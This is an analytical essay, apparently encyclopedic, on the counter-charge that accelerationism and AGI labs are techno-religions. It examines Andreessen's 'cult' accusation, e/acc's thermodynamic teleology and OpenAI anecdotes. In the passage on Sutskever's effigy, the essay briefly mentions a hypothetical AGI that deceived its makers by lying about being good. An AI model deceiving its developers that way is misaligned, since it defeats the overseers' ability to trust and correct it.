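# The counter-charge that accelerationism and the AGI labs are the real techno-religions

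## What is the counter-charge, and what was it answering?

Since 2023, investors and technology executives have described the people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence as a cult, or as believers in an apocalyptic religion. Some of the accused, and several critics on neither side, have responded with the counter-charge that the real religious believers are the accusers and the companies building the technology.

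Two men made versions of these accusations in the autumn of 2025. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who wants all work on superhuman AI stopped, told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that AI developers had a god-shaped hole in their souls and had created a "trendy millenarian cult" to fill it. Later that day, he took the microphone at another session and berated Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, according to an account from The Verge that appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025). About eight weeks later, Sankar told the New York Times, in a remark quoted by Gizmodo, that Silicon Valley's secularists were "filling the God-shaped hole in their heart with A.G.I."

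Miller thinks superhuman AI would ruin human life or end it, while Sankar wants AI used across American industry and calls Silicon Valley's talk of doom a fund-raising "shtick". Yet both were criticizing much the same people, the staff and backers of a few Californian companies.

### The parties

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though the companies pursuing it define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An AGI lab is a company whose stated aim is to build either, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

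AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that governments or companies should slow it, regulate it or make it safe first. Their opponents call them "doomers". The most famous advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who holds that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. His readers gathered on LessWrong, a web forum he founded in 2009, and are known as rationalists. Many of them also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. EA began with donations to fight extreme poverty, but by 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat to humanity's existence, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Justen discloses working at a journalism centre supported by the main EA funder.) The camp grew beyond these circles in 2023, when Geoffrey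 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, joined the warnings. A description that fits rationalists and effective altruists may not fit these newer members.

An accelerationist is anyone who favours the fastest possible development of AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a narrower movement that began on Twitter in late 2022 and justifies this speed partly by thermodynamics. Many accelerationists have no interest in the physics. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has publicly supported e/acc, but he argues for speed mostly on ordinary economic grounds. Fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024, according to Justen, and the outlook has spread to the group of investors and officials around the Trump administration whom Justen calls the Tech Right.

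The labs are harder to place. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they kept building AI. Some safety advocates see Anthropic as the careful company that might prevent disaster, while others, especially those close to Yudkowsky, see it as just another firm in the race, and a hypocritical one. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan describes parties where half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct.

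Part of the reason is that the camps have common origins. In the 1990s Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, belonged to the same mailing list, the Extropians, whose members looked forward to technology removing every human limit. Around 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours, as fast as possible, and called that goal "the Interim Meaning of Life". In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. So each camp can find religious-sounding statements in the other's past, sometimes by people who have since changed sides.

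### The cult charge

The accusation got its best-known form on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, in Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen first makes two arguments about the substance, both open to dispute. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error because, he says, AI is code that people own and control, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then asks what testable hypothesis the pessimists have and what would falsify it, and complains that their usual answer is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen.

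He then suggests three motives for the alarm, though he says he would not normally discuss motives. Some of the alarmed are inflating the importance of their own work, as he thinks Robert Oppenheimer did when he agonised over the atomic bomb. Others are paid to be alarmed. Finally, he writes that "AI risk" has developed into a cult.

Andreessen argues this by pointing to California, which has produced thousands of cults, many of them harmless and a few, like the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, lethal. The AI-risk cult, in his telling, has drawn in industry experts and rich donors, including until recently the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. He also sees in it the old pattern of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, which a devout few will bring about or survive. He copies Wikipedia's definition and inserts AI terms in square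 brackets. The dramatic events that can change the world become AI bans and airstrikes on data centres, and the purified world that follows, where believers receive their reward, becomes one with AI bans in it.

The comparison is weak at that last step, because someone who expects everybody to die is not expecting a reward. Andreessen partly concedes this by adding that the believers might at least be acknowledged to have been right all along.

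Andreessen uses the cult comparison to explain where the warnings about AI come from. The doomers sound extreme, he writes, because they have "whipped themselves into a frenzy" and not because they know something other people don't, and their beliefs "should not determine the future of laws and society". If the warnings come from faith, a legislator can put them aside without working through the reasons given for them. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that shouting "cult" does not respond to the question whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs himself says in the same note that he can see no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. His complaint is fair to the cult passage but a little unfair to the toaster argument, which is a response, if a thin one.

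Later versions are shorter and cruder. In April 2026, on the day somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Andreessen wrote on X that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear responsibility for their followers' violence. Five months later Sankar returned to the theme on Fox News. He called EA the dominant culture of the AI labs and "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" whose prophecies have no root in technical reality. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), a sympathetic opinion piece, quotes him at greater length. He used the word "cult" the same way Andreessen did. Sankar said Americans should not take the warnings at face value because they come from a "specific religious ideology" that has captured the researchers, not from brilliant technologists foreseeing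 immense risks.

Sankar also chose a wider target than Andreessen, who aimed mainly at the people who want AI restricted. Sankar included the labs in the cult, and said that the same people who prophesy the end of humanity are obsessed with creating "a machine god", an accusation similar to Miller's.

The same speakers like to accuse their opponents both of being cultists, who believe too much, and of having a fund-raising shtick, which they may not believe at all. These accusations are in tension. Andreessen handles this with a scheme borrowed from the economics of Prohibition, in which reform movements contain "Baptists", who sincerely think the world needs saving, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. A movement can certainly contain both, but the cult charge applies only to the Baptists, so a critic has to decide which of the two any particular person is.

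### You too

In its simplest form, the counter-charge is a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which answers an accusation by saying that the accuser is guilty of the same thing. People who have been called a cult reply that their accusers hold beliefs at least as religious as their own, so either the charge fails or the accusers are the ones to distrust.

Those are two different conclusions, but people who make the argument often move from one to the other as if they were the same. To show that the charge fails, they only need to find on Andreessen's side what he calls religious in the doomers, and his own essay makes this easy. He fills in the definition of millenarianism so that the transformed world believers await is "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world", and he himself promises utopia. He announces that he has come to bring the good news. He says that every child will have an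 AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", and that developing the technology is a moral obligation we owe to our children and our future. If talk like that makes a cult, he is in one; otherwise, he needs other evidence against the doomers. Either way, the accusation no longer counts against the doomers in particular, and the argument doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

It takes more to show that the accelerationists or the labs deserve distrust. The speaker has to agree with Andreessen that resembling a religion is a reason for distrust, and then show that the resemblance is worse on the other side. Anyone who concludes both that the people Andreessen accused are cleared and that their accusers deserve distrust is relying on a premise for the second conclusion that they rejected to reach the first.

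Miller was plainly trying to create distrust when he called for conservatives to treat AI developers as "apostates to our faith", which is an attack rather than a defence. Maréchal (2026) is also on the attack in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asking why Americans are betting the economy and the future of democracy on cult-like beliefs about AGI. She criticises the whole pursuit of AGI and isn't defending doomers. Strictly speaking, "you too" can only come from someone who has been accused, so the same charge from an outsider is a new accusation and needs its own evidence.

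### Religion, cult, eschatology

People in this dispute use these three terms interchangeably, but each is a different accusation. Sankar, for example, used "religion", "cult-like belief" and "doomsday cult" in quick succession.

Andreessen uses "cult" to describe a group and what it may do. His examples are mostly organisations that ended in deaths, and he illustrated his post of April 2026 with a photograph of Charles Manson. Supporting this charge would require facts about how the members live, who leads them and whether they can leave. Other writers mean much less by the word. In a 2023 column for The Economist, also online as *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Henry Farrell calls both accelerationists and doomers cults, and seems to mean something like rival sects, each with its own creed. Maréchal uses "cult-like" to describe beliefs and the money staked on them.

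The charge of "religion" concerns what people believe and what the belief gives them. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former transhumanist who grew up evangelical, told Religion News Service that the ideas behind the AGI race amount to a "secular religion", since they offer immortality and a paradise without suffering. Whether the word is an insult depends on the audience. For Farrell's readers, a religion of engineers is faintly ridiculous. Miller was speaking to a hall of mostly Christian conservatives, with clergy giving benedictions, so he objected to AI developers having a false god rather than to their having a faith.

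"Eschatology" is the narrowest of the three terms. It means a doctrine of how the present world ends and what follows, and it requires neither a guru nor a deity. Torres uses it to say that doomers and accelerationists, who seem to disagree about everything, are in a "clash of eschatologies" within one family. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, applies it to Elon Musk's remark that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn first took this for an economic forecast, then decided it was a vision of the end times, with the lion lying down beside the lamb. The term is probably the easiest to justify, because anyone who expects AI to transform everything has a view about how the present order ends. It also proves the least for that reason, since a forecast can have the shape of an eschatology and still be right.

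### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

- **Late 2022:** e/acc takes shape on Twitter, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** an open letter asks the labs for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky replies in Time that a pause is too little.
- **May 2023:** the heads of the leading labs sign the statement on extinction.
- **6 June 2023:** Andreessen calls AI risk a cult.
- **16 October 2023:** Andreessen publishes his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which Fortune (2023) counted the words "We believe" 113 times.
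- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires Altman for reasons it does not make clear, and Andreessen posts "E/acc!", as Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*.
- **December 2023:** Farrell describes the dispute as a religious schism, at the end of a year in which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", their acronym for seven linked ideologies that they think drive the pursuit of AGI.
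- **September 2025:** Miller confronts Sankar.
- **30 October 2025:** the New York Times releases its interview with Sankar, Interesting Times' *What Palantir Sees* (2025).
- **10 April 2026:** an attacker firebombs Altman's gate, and each camp blames the other's rhetoric.
- **16 September 2026:** Fox News posts the clip of Sankar on the "doomsday cult".
- **17 September 2026:** Maréchal publishes her article on the cult of AI.
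- **18 November 2026:** Kahn calls the leaders of the technology industry "deeply religious".

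## What does effective accelerationism claim about physics and purpose?

Effective accelerationism is the easiest target for the counter-charge because its founders wrote that the universe favours certain futures and that people should help bring them about. That is a teleology, a view that a process tends towards a particular end. The founders also said they derived it from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, so a physicist can check at least part of it.

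According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several people replied by asking what e/acc was. Jezos and bayeslord, also a pseudonym, set out their reasoning on 10 July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a page of bullet points that they describe as quickly put together. The movement gathered a following in late 2022. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer with a background in physics who founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (2023) made his name public in December 2023.

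### The founders' argument

Put in order, the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* goes roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). Verdon and Bayeslord call this "dissipative adaptation" and credit the physicist Jeremy England.
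2. Life is a result of this tendency. Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence is another, working on a shorter timescale.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" competing for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence too.
4. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
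5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Verdon and Bayeslord put "will of the universe" in quotation marks and explain it as a thermodynamic bias, so they probably don't think the universe has intentions. But they do think we should act in line with that bias.

Most of effective accelerationism's practical advice concerns government. Its proponents want the market to find uses for new technologies because, they argue, regulators work from crude models of society and never have enough information, and a mistake at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. They also cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which ties the rate at which a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness within it. From this they conclude that society should keep as much variety as possible in everything, and that regulation slows progress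 by reducing variety. This is a loose use of the theorem, which concerns differences in fitness. Plenty of the variety in a society, such as ten incompatible railway gauges, does not improve anyone's fitness.

The notes also contain the passages that alarm AI safety advocates most. The founders write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, and some of them, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence will have to move into something non-biological if it is to reach the stars. They dismiss the worry that our successors might be "zombies", highly intelligent but with no inner experience, by claiming without evidence that such minds would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. A reader commenting on the notes asked why consciousness would help at all, since if it uses energy,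 an optimiser should do better without it. Defenders have answered on LessWrong that Verdon doesn't welcome a machine that kills everyone, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That may be so, but it is a belief about what has value, and he can't have derived it from thermodynamics.

### What Jeremy England showed

The physics is real, though Verdon and Bayeslord describe it carelessly. They derive dissipative adaptation from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that merges three separate results. England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made his best-known contribution in *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), which derived a lower limit on the heat that something must give off when it copies itself.

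He started with a more general question. Suppose a system sits in surroundings at a fixed temperature, which physicists call a heat bath, and changes from one observable condition, I, to another, II. In his main example, I is a dish with one bacterium in it and II is the same dish with two. England showed that

β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ln[π(II→I)/π(I→II)] + ΔS_int ≥ 0

where

- β is one divided by the temperature of the bath, with temperature measured in units of energy;
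- ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the heat the system releases into the bath on the way from I to II, averaged over all the microscopic routes it might take;
- π(I→II) is the probability that a system prepared in condition I is in condition II after a set time;
- π(II→I) is the probability that, after the same length of time again, it is back in condition I;
- ln is the natural logarithm;
- ΔS_int is the change in the system's own internal entropy.

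The first and last terms add up to the total entropy that the change produces. The middle term measures how hard the change is to undo. One bacterium often becomes two, but the reverse, two bacteria turning back into one and some broth, almost never happens. The fraction is therefore tiny, and its logarithm is a large negative number that the other two terms must offset. If a change is a million times more likely than its reversal, total entropy must rise by at least the logarithm of a million, about 14 in these units, whatever the mechanism.

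Gavin Crooks had already shown that a single microscopic trajectory is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor that grows exponentially with the heat released along the way. England averaged this result over all the trajectories from I to II and used a standard inequality for exponentials to get the bound. If I and II both cover every possible arrangement of the system, the two probabilities are equal and the formula reduces to the second law of thermodynamics, which is that total entropy does not fall on average.

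He then applied it to things that reproduce. If each replicator makes copies at a rate g and falls apart at a rate δ, the entropy produced per copy must be at least ln(g/δ). For a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour, using an RNA half-life of about four years, he calculated a minimum heat of 7 kilocalories per mole. Measurements put the actual figure near 10, fairly close to the limit. DNA lasts far longer, which raises the minimum to 16, more than the reaction can supply, so a DNA version could not copy itself that way at that speed.

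This is an elegant result, and it is easy to see why it excited people. The inequality sets a minimum on the entropy an irreversible change must produce, but it doesn't determine which changes will happen. It doesn't make it likely that a bacterium will appear in the dish, or that its descendants will build cities.

Some of England's own conclusions fit badly with the idea that physics favours greater and smarter civilisations. He wrote that, of two replicators alike in other respects, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster, which suits the accelerationist argument. But he also pointed out that a replicator can raise its potential growth rate by being less organised and less durable, since flimsy copies are easier to make. The preprint of the same paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, is even harder to reconcile with a cosmic will. In it, England (2012)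 wrote that self-replication is "something that happens relative to an observer". At the level of atoms there are only particles changing places, and someone has to decide which arrangements count as a bacterium before anyone can count copies.

Other physicists have examined the derivation. In *Biology and nonequilibrium*, Ruelle (2015) recovered the general inequality by a different route. He judged that it rested on serious physical ideas but said the biological discussion deserved more scrutiny. He also said that whether the bacteria are alive or dead makes no difference to the rough estimates involved.

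Kolchinsky (2024) scrutinized England's result in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*. He accepts the general inequality but not the usual reading of the version with g and δ. His simplest argument extends England's calculation from one replicator becoming two to a population growing from n to n + 1. The entropy produced per copy must then be at least ln(g/δ) + ln n. Since n can be as large as you like, every copy would have to produce infinite entropy. Kolchinsky concludes that no physically possible replicator can both multiply at a fixed rate per head and decay at a fixed rate per head back into its raw materials. Real organisms usually decay into something else, as a dead bacterium doesn't turn back into sugar. Growth and decay are then independent processes, and no universal law connects their rates to the heat given off. If he is right, even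 the claim that replicators that give off more heat grow faster has no general proof.

### From a minimum cost to a direction

England's bound compares a change with its reversal, but e/acc's argument requires comparing a future that has more intelligence with one that has less. Verdon and Bayeslord rely on England's later hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, for that comparison.

The idea is that when an outside force keeps pushing a collection of particles, the particles sometimes fall into an arrangement that absorbs energy unusually well. That energy can carry them over a barrier they could not otherwise cross, and once it has dissipated as heat, they can't easily get back. Over time, the collection comes to look as if it had adapted to the force. England offered this as a hypothesis to test in particular systems. He also allowed that dissipation need not keep rising, because absorbing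 a lot of energy sometimes breaks things.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, is the most careful attempt to work out what England's theory would mean for e/acc. Its writer thinks the mathematics is correct and asks what anyone can predict with it. The first problem it raises is that the theory covers only systems on which some outside force does work, such as a planet in sunlight. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it, so the theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, which e/acc says has a bias.

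The Earth does meet the conditions, but the theory predicts very little there. Other things being equal, it favours outcomes that dissipate more energy, but it also favours outcomes closer to thermal equilibrium, which is where dead things end up. Working out which effect wins requires the detailed chemistry that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Life also doesn't obviously add to dissipation. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury has no life, but it takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth, because it is closer to the sun, though smaller.

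This seems nearly decisive against step 4 as Verdon and Bayeslord state it. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that, in the right conditions, physics allows and sometimes favours the self-organisation of matter. Few people would dispute that claim, and a legislator couldn't use it to decide how fast to build data centres.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the universe did favour intelligence, step 5 would not follow. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that you can't conclude what ought to be from what is, unless you add a premise about what is good.

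Effective altruists, whose name e/acc parodies, have made the rudest version of this objection, that e/acc worships entropy. As they describe it, e/acc holds that the universe's purpose is to increase entropy as fast as possible, so ours must be too. They call this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of treating something as good because it is natural. A reader made the same point in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor tells her child that the universe wills the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body to return to the soil.

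Verdon and Bayeslord describe life and intelligence as a very special state of matter that we should preserve, and treat entropy as only a byproduct, so it isn't quite fair to say that they worship entropy. Near the start, they say the universe favours matter that captures free energy and converts it to entropy, but by the time they reach the "will of the universe", civilisations are converting free energy to "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, whereas utility, in any sense that could guide a decision, depends on what somebody wants. The change of word therefore brings in a premise about what is good, which the physics didn't supply.

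Another reader defended the notes against the doctor and similar examples. He wrote that the idea is to recognise life as the thing worth expanding, rather than to accept whatever happens as the universe's will, so a virus that wipes out humanity would be bad. This is a better position than the founders' own. It also supplies the value premise that Hume said such an argument needs, that life is worth expanding, but anyone who already believes that doesn't need England's physics to support it.

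The best defense of e/acc makes no moral claims. In a Twitter thread on the is-ought problem, an e/acc supporter claimed to derive what ought to be from thermodynamics by taking "ought" to mean "probable", and admitted to mixing up the two meanings on purpose. The supporter's serious argument was that people get their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the value systems that survive will be those that helped their holders grow. On this view, e/acc is a forecast about which cultures will survive, so it can't commit the naturalistic fallacy.

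This is partly right, since a country that forbids a useful technology may well lose ground to one that allows it. The forecast also supports some conditional advice, that people who want their values to last should choose ones that help their society grow. But selection doesn't reward speed as such. A culture that builds something that destroys it disappears just as surely as one that stagnates, and doomers and accelerationists were already arguing about whether AI is such a thing. Lasting is also different from being right, as the long history of successful slave-owning empires shows. And the founders do more than forecast. They write about what e/acc aims to do and what we should seek, and they call working towards non-biological intelligence one of the best ways to advance civilisation.

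Fans of e/acc also believe that faster profit-driven innovation is both a moral good and inevitable, according to Mother Jones. If it is inevitable, it's hard to see why they need a movement. The LessWrong writer similarly argues that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if we have a choice about growth, the universe's preference can't be very strong. Verdon could reply that he claimed only a bias, and that a bias can be real and still leave room for effort. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the argument some supporters fall back on when pressed on Hume, that people who fight the universe lose.

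### "Meta-religion" and "not a cult"

Critics who call e/acc a religion can quote Verdon himself. In tweets that Forbes collected for its profile, he defined e/acc at various times as "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality", "a memetic optimism virus", "a hypercognitive biohack" and "not a cult".

Critics who quote only the first two are being selective, as are supporters who quote only the last. The list reads like someone trying out slogans. Verdon more or less said so when he told Forbes that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. The other defence of e/acc is that it is partly a joke. Its founder's pseudonym is a pun on Jeff Bezos, and the movement spread through memes.

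The tweets are easier to explain as jokes than the notes, which are long and mostly earnest. In the notes, Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and hastening its limit, the "technocapital singularity". Sympathetic outsiders also took them seriously. The investor Joe Lonsdale, for example, acknowledged the memes when introducing a podcast episode about e/acc, but also called it "a cohesive framework".

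The founders' and their friends' accounts of what the physics did for them are better evidence than any slogan. In March 2023 several of them talked on Twitter's audio service, in a conversation transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon recalled that the group used to hang out online and "talk about the meaning of life". Another speaker said that understanding the physics had pulled him out of a "nihilistic rabbit hole", in which nothing had any point because the universe would one day run out of usable energy. The remedy is odd, because a civilisation that consumes free energy faster can only bring that day closer. But he found consolation in a theory of the cosmos, and he doesn't seem to be joking. Whether that makes e/acc a religion depends on the test one applies. Torres counts e/acc as a variant of the TESCREAL ideologies.

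### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" looks more like a creed than anything Verdon wrote. Andreessen begins by saying that we are being lied to, then presents his beliefs as the truth in a long series of "We believe" sentences, and later names the enemy. He writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He ends with a list of "patron saints of techno-optimism" that includes Beff Jezos, as Forbes noted.

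The form proves little, since political manifestos have always been full of beliefs and enemies, and Andreessen was clearly having fun with the saints. His arguments are mostly economic. He appeals to Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner can gather the knowledge held by millions of buyers and sellers. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, with the rest going to everyone else. Like Verdon, he calls the market a form of intelligence, but he bases this on Hayek's argument, which doesn't depend on Jeremy England's physics.

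The founders' case against regulation can also be made without the physics. They argue that officials have poor information and crude models, which is Hayek's argument restated in the terms of control engineering. Many people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles seem to have held an even simpler view, that new technology generally makes life better and that delaying AI would be like delaying penicillin.

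Critics of e/acc's politics think its cosmology adds little. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post by a writer on older forms of accelerationism, dismisses e/acc as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White is equally hard on effective altruism, and thinks both movements put a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. If they are right, the counter-charge that e/acc is a religion applies only to the veneer. Refuting the "will of the universe" would not refute Andreessen's economics, which someone who wants to slow AI would still have to answer. Ezra Klein of the New York Times, quoted in Fortune, attacked the politics directly, calling it "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". He expected its contempt for so much of society to turn people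 against growth, a tactical objection that doesn't depend on whether e/acc is a religion.

### E/acc in 2026

The movement was most fashionable around the end of 2023. Forbes counted several dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley, besides Andreessen, who had begun to align with it, including Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Elon Musk praised Verdon's memes, and Sam Altman jokingly sparred with Verdon.

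If Justen is right, the label has since faded while the outlook has spread. It is hard to know how many people ever believed the physics, because anyone could add "e/acc" to a Twitter name without accepting a theory of entropy. The physics plays no visible part in the cult dispute now, and neither Andreessen nor Sankar appealed to it in their 2026 attacks. Sankar's complaint about a "machine god" would apply well to Verdon and Bayeslord, who looked forward to intelligence leaving biology behind.

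## What have AGI lab leaders said and done that critics call religious?

Verdon and Bayeslord wrote their creed down, so anyone can check it against the physics. The AGI labs have no equivalent text. Critics who call the labs religious rely on a few anecdotes and quotations, mostly about OpenAI, that people often repeat without context. Some of these hold up well, but others have almost nothing to do with the labs.

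Many of the examples critics cite come from one journalist, Karen Hao, who began reporting on OpenAI in 2019 and published *Empire of AI*, a highly critical history of the company, in 2025. Many of her sources are anonymous, and OpenAI did not cooperate with the book.

### Sutskever's chant and effigy

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic in November 2023, days after Sutskever and three other board members fired Altman. The programmer Willison (2023) recommended the article for details he had seen nowhere else.

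Three employees told Hao and Warzel that Sutskever had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He liked to tell colleagues to "feel the AGI", meaning they should sense how close they were to the company's goal, and at the 2022 holiday party he led the staff in chanting it. Employees turned the phrase into an emoji for the company's chat system.

The chant was a ritual in roughly the way that chants at a sales conference are. People shouted a slogan together a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the emoji suggests that many of them found it funny. The three employees' comments about Sutskever are stronger evidence because they worked with him, but those comments describe only one man's manner.

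Sutskever burned a wooden effigy at a leadership retreat in 2023, according to two people familiar with the event. He had commissioned it from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, one that doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended. According to Hao's book, the effigy stood for a hypothetical AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good until it turned out to be lying, and Sutskever told the others it was their duty to destroy it.

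This was certainly a ritual, which a senior leader planned and performed for the other leaders. But burning a machine doesn't usually express worship of it. Sutskever was dramatising a promise to destroy OpenAI's own product if it proved deceitful, which is the sort of promise AI safety advocates want the labs to make. The story therefore supports Sankar's view that the doomers and the labs belong to one cult better than it supports a doomer's claim that only the other side is religious.

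### The bunker and the rapture

Hao's other famous story about Sutskever appeared in May 2025 in The Atlantic's adaptation of her book. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the adaptation at length and notes that it draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees.

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever mentioned to a group of researchers what would happen once they were all in the bunker. One of them asked what bunker he meant. He replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, because governments would badly want the technology and the scientists behind it would need protection. Going in, he said, would be optional. Two other people confirmed to Hao that he had talked about a bunker.

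The researcher also told her that some people at OpenAI, including Sutskever, "believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture."

This is one unnamed researcher's description of what colleagues believe, not a profession of faith by any of them. The researcher may also have said "literally" only for emphasis, as people often do. In the version of the rapture most familiar to Americans, Christ takes believers up to heaven before a period of disasters begins, so someone who expected it wouldn't need a bunker. Sutskever's stated reason for wanting one was that governments might come after his staff, which is a political fear, even if a grandiose one. The researcher may well have been right that Sutskever expected AGI to end the present order of things. That would make his view an eschatology in the loose sense, but it was the researcher who called it a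 rapture.

Later writers have dropped these qualifications. Futurism's *Hunker Down* at least attributes the quotation to the researcher. Vice says that the remark is not metaphorical and that those involved "mean a literal rapture", though nobody quoted in the story was in a position to confirm this. By the end of the year, *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the policy research organisation RAND, had repeated the line, slightly reworded and without mentioning the bunker. Readers who find the claim in all three may mistake them for independent sources.

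### Altman on religions and descendants

The RAND commentary also mentions that Sam Altman has compared starting a technology company to starting a religion. He made the comparison in 2013, two years before he co-founded OpenAI, in a short blog post called *Successful people*. In it, he repeated a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, then an executive at Microsoft, which ends "The most successful people create religions." Altman wrote that the saying made him think the best founders don't set out to start companies, but are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion" and find that a company is the easiest way to do it.

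The post doesn't mention AI. Altman was advising start-ups, and he concluded that big companies rarely come from "pivots", the industry's word for dropping one business idea and trying another. He was using religion as a metaphor for commitment. Hao put the passage at the front of her book, where it reads like a confession. Calfkicker's *Before OpenAI, Sam Altman Argued the Most Powerful Companies Function Like Religions* goes further and misquotes him, so that he seems to be explaining the best way to build a religion. The post still matters as evidence about recruitment, because Altman noticed early how useful a quasi-religious mission is to a founder.

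Altman made a more substantial remark in a December 2017 post called "The Merge", where he wrote that we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants. He thought people and machines had already begun to merge, since phones tell us what to do and search engines decide what we think. He guessed that if we don't merge with digital intelligence, we may create it and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He thought a merger was probably the best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.

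Altman was serious, and this comes closer to doctrine than anything else he has said on the subject. It covers where humanity is going and how people might survive the change. It also partly shares the e/acc founders' lack of allegiance to biology, although Altman wanted humans to be part of whatever came next. But he offered it as a guess, and in the post he asked the world to take the matter seriously and begin to coordinate.

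Collections of such quotations tend to mix religious language with ordinary forecasts. *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, an Associated Press article in The Independent, includes Altman's statement that humans are about to stop being the smartest thing on the planet, which is a forecast with no religious language in it.

### A church and a group house

Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and then at Uber, founded a church of AI. In 2017 Mark Harris reported in Wired, partly from official filings, that Levandowski had set up a religious non-profit called Way of the Future to develop and promote a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Levandowski told Harris that he didn't mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes, but that he didn't know what else to call something a billion times smarter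 than the smartest human. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein remembers the humanist rabbi Sherwin Wine making a similar point as a joke, saying that there is no God but that he had never ruled one out for the future.

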